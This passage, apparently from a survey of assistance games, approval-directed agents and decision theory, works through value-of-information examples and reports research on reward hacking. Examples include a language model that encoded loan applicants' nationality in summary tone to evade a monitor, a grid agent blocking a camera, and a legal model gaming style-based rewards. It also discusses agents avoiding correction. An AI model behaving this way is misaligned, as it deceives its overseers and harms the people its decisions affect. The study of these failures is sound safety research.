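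Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting this way is generally not the best way to help the robot learn. In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies, and the robot doesn't know how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. The human makes two items, then the robot makes more.

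Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can make 20 paperclips, 20 staples, or 14 of each. Each paperclip is worth $w$ and each staple $1-w$, where every $w$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. The true $w$ is 0.55. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.1, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes the human simply chose the more valuable option learns only that $w$ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 20 paperclips, which have an expected value of 15 but a true value of 11. Adding the human's two paperclips brings the total true value to 12.1.

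If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this to mean that the human likes them about equally, the robot will make 14 of each. The total is $1+14=15$. The human gave up 0.1 to send a clearer message and gained 3 from the robot's response. Neither player needed a separate reward for teaching or learning.

However, the human and the robot must interpret the message in the same way. The paper's optimal pair of policies represents the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. A person who makes one of each out of habit would mislead a robot that follows its policy from this pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a real robot would also have to cope with uncertainty about the human's strategy.

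*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance with systems that first learn a reward and then act on it. It derives further behaviours for the robot, including preparing for several goals before it knows which is right and asking only the questions that matter. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie while the person it works for is out and can't answer questions. It doesn't know which filling the person wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust and asks about the filling later. It asks what to do with spoiled ingredients only if it finds some.

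Joint planning produces both behaviours from one calculation. Suppose three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question reduces the value by 0.05 (these numbers are also constructed). Asking about the filling raises the expected value from one third to 1 before that reduction, so it is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the fruit has gone off, in which case knowing how to dispose of it would be worth 0.5. Asking about disposal in advance is worth 0.005, which is less than the 0.05 lost by asking, so the robot should wait until it has looked at the fruit. A system designed simply to reduce its uncertainty about the person's preferences might well ask about disposal first, if that was what it knew least about.

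### Reward now and options for later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result that shows how preparation and immediate reward trade off. It studies a special assistance game in which the robot learns nothing more about the reward until a random time $t$, when the human reveals it completely. The paper's everyday examples include an empty restaurant that must prepare before any customer has ordered. The work is also a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

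Once the robot knows the reward function, it simply follows the best policy for it. The question is what to do beforehand. The theorem splits the value of the robot's earlier policy $\pi$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,E\!\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\right]}_{\text{average reward until correction}}+\underbrace{E\!\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\right]}_{\text{ability to optimise once corrected}}$$

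Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward function. $\mathrm{POWER}(s)$ measures how well the robot could do from state $s$ if it knew the true reward function, averaged over all the candidates. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the two parts on the same scale.

The first part is plug-in planning. If the robot is never corrected, the second part vanishes and the robot can do no better than maximise the average reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir showed. If all states have the same average reward, only the second part matters and the robot should keep its options open. If every state leaves the robot equally able to pursue whatever goal it is given, only the first part matters.

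The result is simplest when the chance of correction is the same at every step, say $p$. The robot can then treat each state as if it paid

$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,E\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the best achievable value from $s$ under reward function $R$. It also discounts the future by $(1-p)\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$.

Turner and colleagues mention an Uber driver waiting for a passenger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver can wait at a café or at a busy junction. The café has an average reward of 1 per minute, and once a request arrives, the driver can expect to achieve 10 from there. The junction is unpleasant, with a reward of 0, but the driver can expect to achieve 14 from there once a request arrives. If $p$ is the chance of a request in any given minute, the café scores $(1-p)+10p$ and the junction scores $14p$. The driver should therefore wait at the junction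 if $p$ is above 20%, and otherwise at the café.

The theorem also gives a reason to avoid side effects that nobody thought to forbid. If a robot pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out, the robot can no longer satisfy any reward function that requires the crate to be elsewhere. Turner's earlier method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues rewrite the solution to their game in a similar form, as average reward minus a penalty for lost ability, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The penalty's weight is $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 20% and 1 when $p$ is 50%. The earlier method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, but the solution to the game rewards gains.

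That reward for gains can be dangerous. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares the world with people may prevent them from correcting it, to better pursue its present objective. It might also wander so far away that nobody can reach it. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the robot's actions don't affect when it is corrected. The assumption also excludes the main choice in the delivery example, where the robot decides whether to pass the user and so whether to hear a correction at all.

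### Whether anyone can do the calculation

Joint planning takes a lot of computation, partly because it involves more than one actor. Computer scientists model several cooperating agents with different private information as a *decentralised partially observed Markov decision process*. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete in the general case, and general methods take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

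Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that assistance games are easier to solve than this. Because $\theta$ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't, the game can be converted into a planning problem for a single actor with hidden information, called a *partially observable Markov decision process* or POMDP. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. They also prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$, not the whole history.

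Solving a POMDP is still PSPACE-hard in general, and nobody has found an efficient method for such problems. Ordinary planning problems, which have no hidden information, can be solved efficiently. The Uber example becomes one of these because the chance of correction is constant and the driver can't affect it, but most conversations with users don't meet those conditions.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments on assistance games took place in small grid worlds, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and used around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. The game in *AssistanceZero* is set in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what it should look like. It has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, so no computer could list them, let alone store a probability for each.

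Their method is therefore an approximation that extends AlphaZero, which learned to play board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In the Minecraft version, the network also predicts what the human will do and which actions will earn reward, and the search uses these predictions to plan. The resulting assistant did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without a planning model. In a study, it reduced the number of actions human participants needed to finish their buildings.

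This is good evidence that joint planning doesn't need an exact posterior. But a building has a definite design in which each block is either right or wrong, so each possible goal is precise even though there are a huge number of them. A request such as "help me write a fair reference for a former colleague" has no comparable set of right and wrong parts. The building assistant also depends on a model of how people build, and would misread them if that model were worse.

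*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies what an assistant can learn over many rounds when the person's preferences may change between them. The human acts on a preference, the assistant responds, and both get the same reward. The paper measures success by *assistance regret*, which compares the pair's joint performance with a benchmark. It proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in what it calls the adaptive setting. Allowing preferences to change makes the model more realistic, but it limits learning in ways that more computing power may not overcome.

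Approximation causes another problem, which *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates with an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. A hedonist who cares only about the next three years might take out a loan that falls due after that. Two years later, the hedonist still cares about the next three years, and so now worries about the debt. The original plan would have gone better if the hedonist had made sure not to care about the debt later. An agent that plans $N$ steps ahead similarly has a reason to modify itself so that at the next step it plans only $N-1$ steps ahead. An exact value learner avoids this conflict between earlier and later selves because its $U$ never changes, but a practical approximation may bring it back.

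The post describes value learners as computationally unrealistic, partly for this reason. AlphaZero-style planning weakens that objection in settings like Minecraft, where the agent can't rewrite how it plans. The objection would matter more for an agent that can edit its own code.

### Options and values that are not on the list

All of this assumes that the right values are on the agent's list. Suppose Alice's travel assistant believes she cares only about speed or money, but she really wants to avoid night flights. Evidence can move probability between speed and money, but it can't give any to a hypothesis that isn't on the list, so the assistant may become very confident in one of two wrong answers.

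London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, argue that agents should therefore sometimes refine their picture of the decision before they maximise anything. They distinguish this from Cyert and DeGroot's approach, in which an agent learns the value of an unknown parameter. In London and Mohseni's model, the agent notices that there are two different ways to do one of its available actions.

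Let $A$ be the action that currently looks best, and let the two versions have values $u_1$ and $u_2$. If the agent hasn't noticed the difference, choosing $A$ will lead to the first version with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. London and Mohseni assume that the agent's current value for $A$ equals the value it expects, on average, to assign to $A$ after refining. They call this the *refinement reflection principle*, and it means the agent can't already expect to revise that value upwards or downwards. They also assume that there is some chance that $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ, and that neither version is certain to happen.

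The proof then takes one line:

$$E[\max(u_1,u_2)]>E[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2]=U_0(A)$$

The larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them, so refining has strictly positive expected value when it is free. This is a counterpart to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility.

Suppose a household robot plans to tidy a study, which it values at 0.5, but hasn't considered whether to stack the loose papers or sort them into folders. On reflection, it might find that one method is worth 0.8 to the owner and the other 0.2, with equal odds on which is which. If it goes ahead without thinking, it is equally likely to use either method, so it gets 0.5 on average. Thinking first lets it choose the better method and get 0.8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.3 in value to think first.

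Thinking uses resources, so the robot needs to know when to stop. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement uses resources worth the same amount, and each is expected to help less than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least the value of the resources used. If successive refinements are worth 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, and each uses resources worth 0.05, the robot should refine twice, for a net gain of 0.3.

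Refinement can also help with the problem of scale. An agent weighing two values normally has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. London and Mohseni prove that if the agent gives some probability to finding a version of an action that is better by both values, refinement may remove the need to decide. Alice's assistant might be unable to say how many dollars an hour is worth, and then notice that flying from a smaller airport is both cheaper and quicker. It can book that flight however much an hour is worth. But this only works if such an option exists, and often none does.

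The same can happen when two people disagree. In the paper's opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. They see a conflict until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. In the extreme case, each person cares only about the part the other doesn't want, and both get twice as much as they would from an even split. An assistant with two users might therefore do better to ask why each wants something before weighing their claims. London and Mohseni's results for two people assume common knowledge, however, and they say the gains may be smaller without it.

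London and Mohseni conclude that agents should treat their utility functions as provisional. This conflicts less than it seems to with Dewey's agent, whose $U$ is fixed from the start. Their theorem requires the agent to have probabilities for what refinement might reveal. Such an agent could add "stop and think" to its list of actions and score it the same way it scores asking the user a question. The gain from refinement also comes from being able to choose between two versions of an action, and a joint planner would value that choice too if it had both versions on its list.

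The harder problem is getting the probabilities, because the robot in the study needs to estimate how much a distinction will matter before it has thought of the distinction. It could use experience, for example by recording how often pausing to think changed its plans in similar tasks and how much that helped. But it would have little relevant experience for new kinds of tasks, where its list is most likely to be missing something.

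## The case for learning which procedures people approve of

A joint planner welcomes correction because it has calculated the value of being corrected. Christiano's other remedy for the delivery robot doesn't require that calculation. If you asked people whether a robot should dodge them so that they can't correct it, they would say no. Christiano suggests in his note on Arbital that the robot could learn this the same way it learns where people want their parcels. It would then have preferences about how it should act, called *preferences about process*, as well as about what it should achieve.

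Christiano adds that such a robot isn't, strictly speaking, learning human values, because the user has no fundamental interest in how it decides and mainly wants the parcel in the right place. "Don't dodge me" is more like a standing instruction that the robot has inferred.

### How an approval-directed agent chooses

*Approval-directed agents*, which Christiano proposed in 2014, make every decision this way. Each has an overseer, usually a person, whose judgement it tries to predict. At each step, the agent lists the actions it could take now and estimates how highly the overseer would rate each one after thinking it over. It takes the action with the highest expected rating, observes what happens, and repeats the process:

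$$a^*=\arg\max_a E[\text{rating}(a)\mid\text{past}]$$

This formula has no sum over complete histories and no policy for later choices, so the agent doesn't have to work out what it might learn later or how it would use the information. The overseer can work that out, or can know from experience that checking with people is a good idea, and rate checking highly. As Christiano says, the value of information still affects what the robot does, because it affects the user's view of what the robot should do.

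Suppose the user in the delivery example rates each route by how the delivery will turn out. A user who wants the house gives both routes a 1. A user who wants the office gives a 1 to the route past the restaurant and a 0 to the other. With the robot's 60/40 odds, the expected ratings are 1 and 0.6, the same scores a joint planner would reach. The user, not the robot, has worked out that a corrected robot would turn round.

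The ratings need to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano's example is an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent crosses. Suppose instead (with invented ratings) that the overseer rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and a slightly slower road 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the slower road. So approval ratings, like value hypotheses, need a meaningful scale, which the overseer has to supply.

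### Why Christiano takes this route seriously

Christiano found treating values as an unknown fact more intuitively attractive, and called the approval approach "more ad hoc and less principled". The approval approach has the advantage of being very easy to adapt to agents with limited reasoning and memory and approximate inference. He thought both approaches were viable, and wrote that he had become much more optimistic about controlling AI since he started taking the approval approach seriously.

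An approval-directed agent can need much less computation than a joint planner. In the 20-step task where a joint planner had to plan for over a million histories, an approval-directed agent choosing between two actions at each step would make only 40 predictions. Some of those predictions may be hard, but the agent never has to compute a posterior over utility functions for futures that don't happen.

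Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. An overseer who rates actions carelessly will probably get a half-hearted assistant, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem from them.

An ad hoc rule learned from a user's approval can lead a robot to choose badly in a case that the rule doesn't fit. Suppose a user has always disliked interruptions during meetings, and the robot is 60% sure that a parcel should go to the house. If a correct delivery is worth 1 and an interruption subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.6, so a joint planner interrupts. An approval-directed robot that has learned "never interrupt a meeting" guesses, and is wrong 40% of the time. The user might well have approved of this interruption, so the robot has to predict the user's considered judgement about the specific case, which is harder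 than learning a general rule.

### Which part of the calculation the overseer takes over

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of this idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through behaviour that its designers wouldn't want. They were particularly concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and neither looks wrong by itself.

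In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r(s,a)+E[v(s')]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $v(s')$ is the total reward to expect from the next state onwards. MONA replaces the second term:

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

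For an agent unsure of human values, $E[v(s')]$ is the part of the expected-value score that comes after the present action. Calculating it requires a forecast of how the world will respond, the policy $\pi$ for later choices, and the weight $P(u\mid h)$ on each value hypothesis after each possible history. The overseer takes over this calculation, while the agent still evaluates the immediate reward and picks the action with the highest total. With a purely approval-directed agent, the overseer evaluates the immediate reward too, and the agent only has to predict ratings.

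The policy $\pi$ can then mean different things. The overseer might estimate how well they could finish the job if they took over after this action, which makes $\pi$ the overseer's own policy. Or they might estimate how useful the action is if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first option safer but probably too restrictive, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out themselves.

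If the overseer's estimate is perfect, moving the term changes nothing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when $r^A$ equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the MONA agent also acts optimally. More usefully for imperfect overseers, they prove that if $r^A$ is the value of letting some expert take over after the action, the agent will do at least as well as that expert. This is because the expert's own next action is always one of the options, so the agent only departs from it for something that scores at least as well.

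The change also removes the agent's reason to avoid corrections. Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but nothing later. A delivery robot trained this way gains nothing from a detour that protects its planned delivery, because the delivery doesn't count toward its score. But it won't seek the user out either, unless the overseer rates that highly.

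### An experiment with loan applications

One of the paper's three test environments shows what long-horizon training can teach a language model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash handles an invented loan application in two steps. It first summarizes the relevant facts, then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only the summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a second copy of the model checks each summary and subtracts up to 1 point for any reference to nationality.

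A model can score higher on this data by cheating, which here means using the applicant's nationality. Whether an applicant's income exceeds their expenses predicts the "correct" decision 70% of the time, but nationality predicts it every time, because the researchers made every applicant who should be accepted Welsh and every applicant who should be rejected English. A decision earns 1 point if it is "correct" and loses 1 if it isn't. The best average score without using nationality is therefore $0.7-0.3=0.4$, while a model that uses nationality can reach 1.

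Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the final decision also trained the summary-writing step, whereas under MONA the reward for each step trained only that step.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision score | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Under 0.002 | Under 0.002 |
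| Effect of changing only the stated nationality | Score falls sharply | Almost none |

The ordinarily trained model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The model described her finances favourably when her application listed her as Welsh, but warned about how little money she had left when it listed her as English. The monitor did not detect this. The results held across five training runs for each method.

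In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries instead of mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. So the monitor, which is the only source of approval for the summaries, seems to have had little influence on them. This makes the overall result harder to interpret. It is still good evidence that a short horizon removes the incentive for a two-step hack, but much weaker evidence that an overseer's foresight can replace the agent's, because the task needed hardly any foresight.

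### Consequences the overseer doesn't foresee

If an overseer can't see why an action is good, the agent won't learn to take it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They accept that MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training.

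They reply that novelty was safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a strange plan that scores well could be a discovery or could exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. Whether giving up such plans is worthwhile depends on how bad the mistakes could be. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems that existed then, because developers could still catch and fix most reward hacking. They intended it for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

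Showing the overseer what happens next is the obvious way to improve their foresight, but it can also bring back the hack. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. A separate model, which received no further training, read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone nudged the other model towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

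So the overseer has to judge in advance whether a plan seems good, without using its outcome. This is a serious restriction, since outcomes are usually the best evidence about consequences. It also conflicts with a remedy for flattery proposed by Liang and colleagues and discussed by Farquhar and colleagues, which is to show raters the simulated results of an AI's advice so that they don't reward advice that merely sounds pleasant. Showing simulated results may help with a single misleading reply, but it can also reward plans that use several steps to produce an attractive result.

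During training, overseers have time to get help with their forecasts by commissioning research or running a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. But traders who noticed a hidden reference to nationality might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the problem, and the overseer would then approve the hack.

Another of the paper's environments, a small grid called Camera Dropbox, tests how accurate the foresight behind the approval has to be. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and pushing both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but made cheating more common. Even with large errors, the agent did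 well without cheating at some horizon. Designers can therefore let the agent plan the next few steps itself and rely on approval only for the consequences beyond them, though outside a toy problem they wouldn't know in advance how many steps are safe.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. The learned overseer uses two simple statistical models, one to predict the chance of the intended behaviour and the other to predict the chance of cheating. Its approval is the first chance minus the second.

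| | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original work, where training ran for about a million steps. The last comes from a run of 1,536 steps. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the second zero is little evidence of safety. The low success rate may be due to a poor overseer or too little training, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes. Most of the new results also come from single runs. Heath's experiment doesn't establish whether MONA works with the kind of imperfect overseer that real systems would have.

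### Approval won by appearances

A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a poor action sound promising. Farquhar and colleagues say plainly that their method can't fix hacks that take a single step, such as a chatbot agreeing with whatever its user believes. (A later section covers how an AI might steer human feedback.)

Preferences about process can have the same problem, because an agent can follow a procedure without serving its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then ignore the results and guess the answer. A delivery robot could similarly drive past the restaurant while its user was looking the other way.

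In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on surface signs of good legal reasoning began to write longer answers with more citations and jargon, and to avoid committing to a conclusion. On 84 test questions, the share of answers in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The paper also proves that if a reward depends only on surface features and doesn't penalise failing to answer, the best policy is never to commit. The researchers had built a diagnostic score to catch this behaviour, but the model learned to exploit that score too.

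This is a warning about overseers who judge by style. It doesn't show that a careful lawyer would have approved of the same answers. It partly fits Christiano's expectation about careless ratings, because the model became evasive and unhelpful instead of pursuing some goal of its own. Still, a client who trusted its confident tone could be harmed.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate AI work. They argue that a single bad action is usually easier to spot than a plan spread over many innocent-looking ones. But smaller steps require more judgements. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require domain expertise and careful annotation, and that every component added to a reward gives the model something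 new to exploit.

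## How the planner should predict its own later choices

An approval-directed agent relies on its overseer to forecast its later choices. A joint planner has to forecast them itself, because the score of an action that opens up options depends on which option the agent will take.

Suppose an AI assistant is buying a train ticket for a user with a meeting in another city. There is a 70% chance that the user will want to go straight home afterwards and a 30% chance that they will want to stay for dinner. The user will say which over lunch, after the assistant has bought the ticket.

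| | User wants to go home | User wants dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Early train | 20 | 0 |
| Late train | 10 | 15 |

A ticket for the early train is worth $0.7 \times 20 = 14$, and one for the late train is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 15 = 11.5$. The assistant could also buy a flexible ticket, which is valid on both trains, but its higher price subtracts 2 from its score. The flexible ticket's score depends on what the assistant will do after lunch.

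| If the user says "home" | If the user says "dinner" | Score of the flexible ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Early train | Late train | 16.5 |
| Early train | Early train | 12 |
| Late train | Late train | 9.5 |
| Late train | Early train | 5 |

The flexible ticket beats the early ticket only if the assistant will listen to the user and act on the answer.

### Working backwards

*Backward induction* scores the flexible ticket by starting with the last choice. If the user says "home", the early train is worth 20 and the late one 10, so the assistant will take the early train. If the user says "dinner", it will take the late train, worth 15. The weighted average of the two branches is $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 15 = 18.5$, and subtracting 2 for the ticket leaves 16.5. This is higher than the other options' scores of 14 and 11.5, so the assistant buys the flexible ticket.

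The planner solves a longer problem the same way. It replaces each final choice with the value of its best option, averages over whatever it might observe just before that choice, and moves back a step. In making this replacement, the planner predicts that the assistant will take the best option, which assumes that the assistant will still be choosing by this table after lunch and will have understood what the user said.

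### Good's theorem

The same kind of reasoning underlies I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected value. Torsell (2024) notes two forerunners in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*: a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof below follows Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*.

Let each $K_i$ be one way things might be, which here can include what people want as well as facts about the world. The agent can choose an action $A_j$, worth $U(A_j,K_i)$ if $K_i$ is true. If the agent chooses now, it gets

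$$\max_j \sum_i P(K_i)\,U(A_j,K_i)$$

Alternatively, it can first make an observation, with possible results $e_k$, and then choose. The expected value of doing so is

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(K_i\mid e_k)\,U(A_j,K_i)$$

Multiplying $P(e_k)$ by $P(K_i\mid e_k)$ gives the joint probability $P(e_k,K_i)$. So write

$$g(k,j)=\sum_i P(e_k,K_i)\,U(A_j,K_i)$$

for the contribution that action $A_j$ makes in the cases where the agent observes $e_k$. Choosing later is then worth $\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$. Choosing now is worth $\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$, because adding up over all the observations gives back the original probabilities. The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum.

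Now let $A_*$ be the action that looks best before observing anything. After any observation, the best action is at least as good as $A_*$, so $\max_j g(k,j) \ge g(k,*)$ for every $k$. Adding these up gives

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)\;\ge\;\sum_k g(k,*)\;=\;\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

which is the theorem. The inequality is strict unless $A_*$ would still be among the best actions after every observation that might occur.

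In the ticket example, the early train contributes 14 from the cases where the user says "home" and 0 from the others. The late train contributes 7 from the "home" cases and 4.5 from the others. Adding up each train's contributions and then picking the larger total gives 14. Picking the larger contribution in each case before adding gives $14+4.5=18.5$. The lunchtime conversation is therefore worth $18.5-14=4.5$ to an assistant that can still choose its train afterwards.

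The assumption about the later self enters in the second formula, which takes the maximum after the observation. Skyrms points out that the agent must be certain it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the action with the highest expected value. He gives two examples of agents who would fail to do this. One is a prisoner whose captor, Khan, is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then picks the worst option. An assistant with either problem would take the late train when the user wanted to go home and the early train when the user wanted dinner. Its average result would be $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$, half what it could get by committing to the early train before lunch, so if it could foresee this, it should refuse to hear the answer.

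The formula also uses the same $U$ before and after the observation, so "best" means best by the present self's standards. By those standards, a later self that updates perfectly but wants something else can do as much damage as one with impaired reasoning.

Skyrms shows that the agent doesn't need to describe its future evidence, or even know what form it will take. It is enough for the agent to trust its future probabilities in the following sense:

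$$P(q \mid \text{my later probability for } q \text{ will be } x)=x$$

An assistant that expects to be 90% sure of "home" after lunch should treat that as a reason to be 90% sure now. The prisoner can't trust himself like this, because he expects to be most confident exactly when he is wrong. (Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that an AI could be certain of updating correctly, which a later section takes up.)

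The theorem has other conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" if stated without them. One is that observing must not spoil the options. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Observing also must not change how other people behave. According to London and Mohseni, Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that people's responses to someone gathering information can leave everyone worse off.

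The result also depends on the decision theory. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take a visible $1,000. If her predictions are 90% accurate, taking only the closed box has an evidential value of $900,000. If the agent looks inside first, it will take the $1,000 as well whatever it sees, since the contents are no longer in doubt. That policy is evidence that the box is empty, so looking first has an evidential value of only $0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$ dollars. The agent can predict this later choice, so it refuses to look even when looking is free.

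### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can turn out badly even though each one seems to suit the person's concerns. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz identified one source of such problems when he showed that people's preferences become inconsistent over time unless they discount delayed rewards exponentially.

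For example, suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Today, a reward of 8 in eleven days is worth $8/12 \approx 0.67$, and a reward of 5 in ten days is worth $5/11 \approx 0.45$, so the person prefers the larger reward. Ten days later, the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger one $8/2=4$, so the person takes the smaller one. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$ for each day of delay. The person then compares 5 with $8\gamma$ on both dates, so their preference doesn't change.

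People who expect such reversals may try to restrict their later choices. Alfred Marshall noticed that the poor preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, even though keeping a stock at home was cheaper. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to use the shape of discounting to explain why people need such commitments. The philosopher Jon Elster used Ulysses as his model case, because Ulysses knew before sailing past the Sirens that their song would make him want to steer towards them.

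Strotz contrasted short-sighted choice with choice that anticipates a later change in preferences, and Peter Hammond developed the contrast in 1976. A *naive* chooser picks the best plan by present standards, takes its first step, and assumes the rest will follow. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what the later self will do and picks the best first step given that prediction. In 1990, Edward McClennen defended a third kind, the *resolute* chooser, who picks the best plan and then carries it out even when a different choice has become more tempting.

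Suppose that hearing the song and sailing on is worth 10 to Ulysses, hearing it while tied to the mast is worth 9 because the ropes hurt, and steering onto the rocks is worth 0.

| How Ulysses chooses | His score for sailing past untied | What he does | What he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | 10 | Stays untied, then steers for the Sirens | 0 |
| With sophistication | 0 | Has the crew tie him up | 9 |
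| Resolutely | 10 | Stays untied and holds his course | 10 |

Resolute choice does best here if Ulysses can manage it. If he has a probability $q$ of holding his course, staying untied is worth $10q$, so he should use the ropes unless $q$ is above 0.9. The naive and resolute versions of Ulysses make the same first move for the same reason, so an observer couldn't tell them apart until the singing started. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* tried to distinguish the three types in an experiment that recorded people's decisions and their evaluations of the problems. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated.

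An agent can also ignore its later choices, which amounts to predicting that it will continue on its present course. For Ulysses, this gives the same score as the naive forecast, but for the ticket assistant it doesn't. If the assistant is inclined towards the early train and ignores the possibility of switching, it scores the flexible ticket at 12 and buys the early ticket, which it scores at 14. A naive assistant would score the flexible ticket at 16.5, because it assumes that it will make the best use of what it hears.

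Resolute planning may be easier for software than for a person, because a designer can store a plan and make the program follow it. The plan should be a policy with branches for what the agent might learn, otherwise the agent will ignore corrections. If the agent judges histories by one fixed standard throughout, as Dewey's value learner does, it doesn't need to be resolute, because its earlier and later judgments already agree. Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning then give the same result, provided that the agent can carry out the calculation.

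### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have debated whether people should plan around their own expected failings. They often use a case that Holly Goldman introduced in 1978 and that Jackson and Pargetter also discussed in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). A student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes them, the student will get an excellent job. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and end up with a decent job. But if he agreed, he would never write the comments, and the student would get no job at all.

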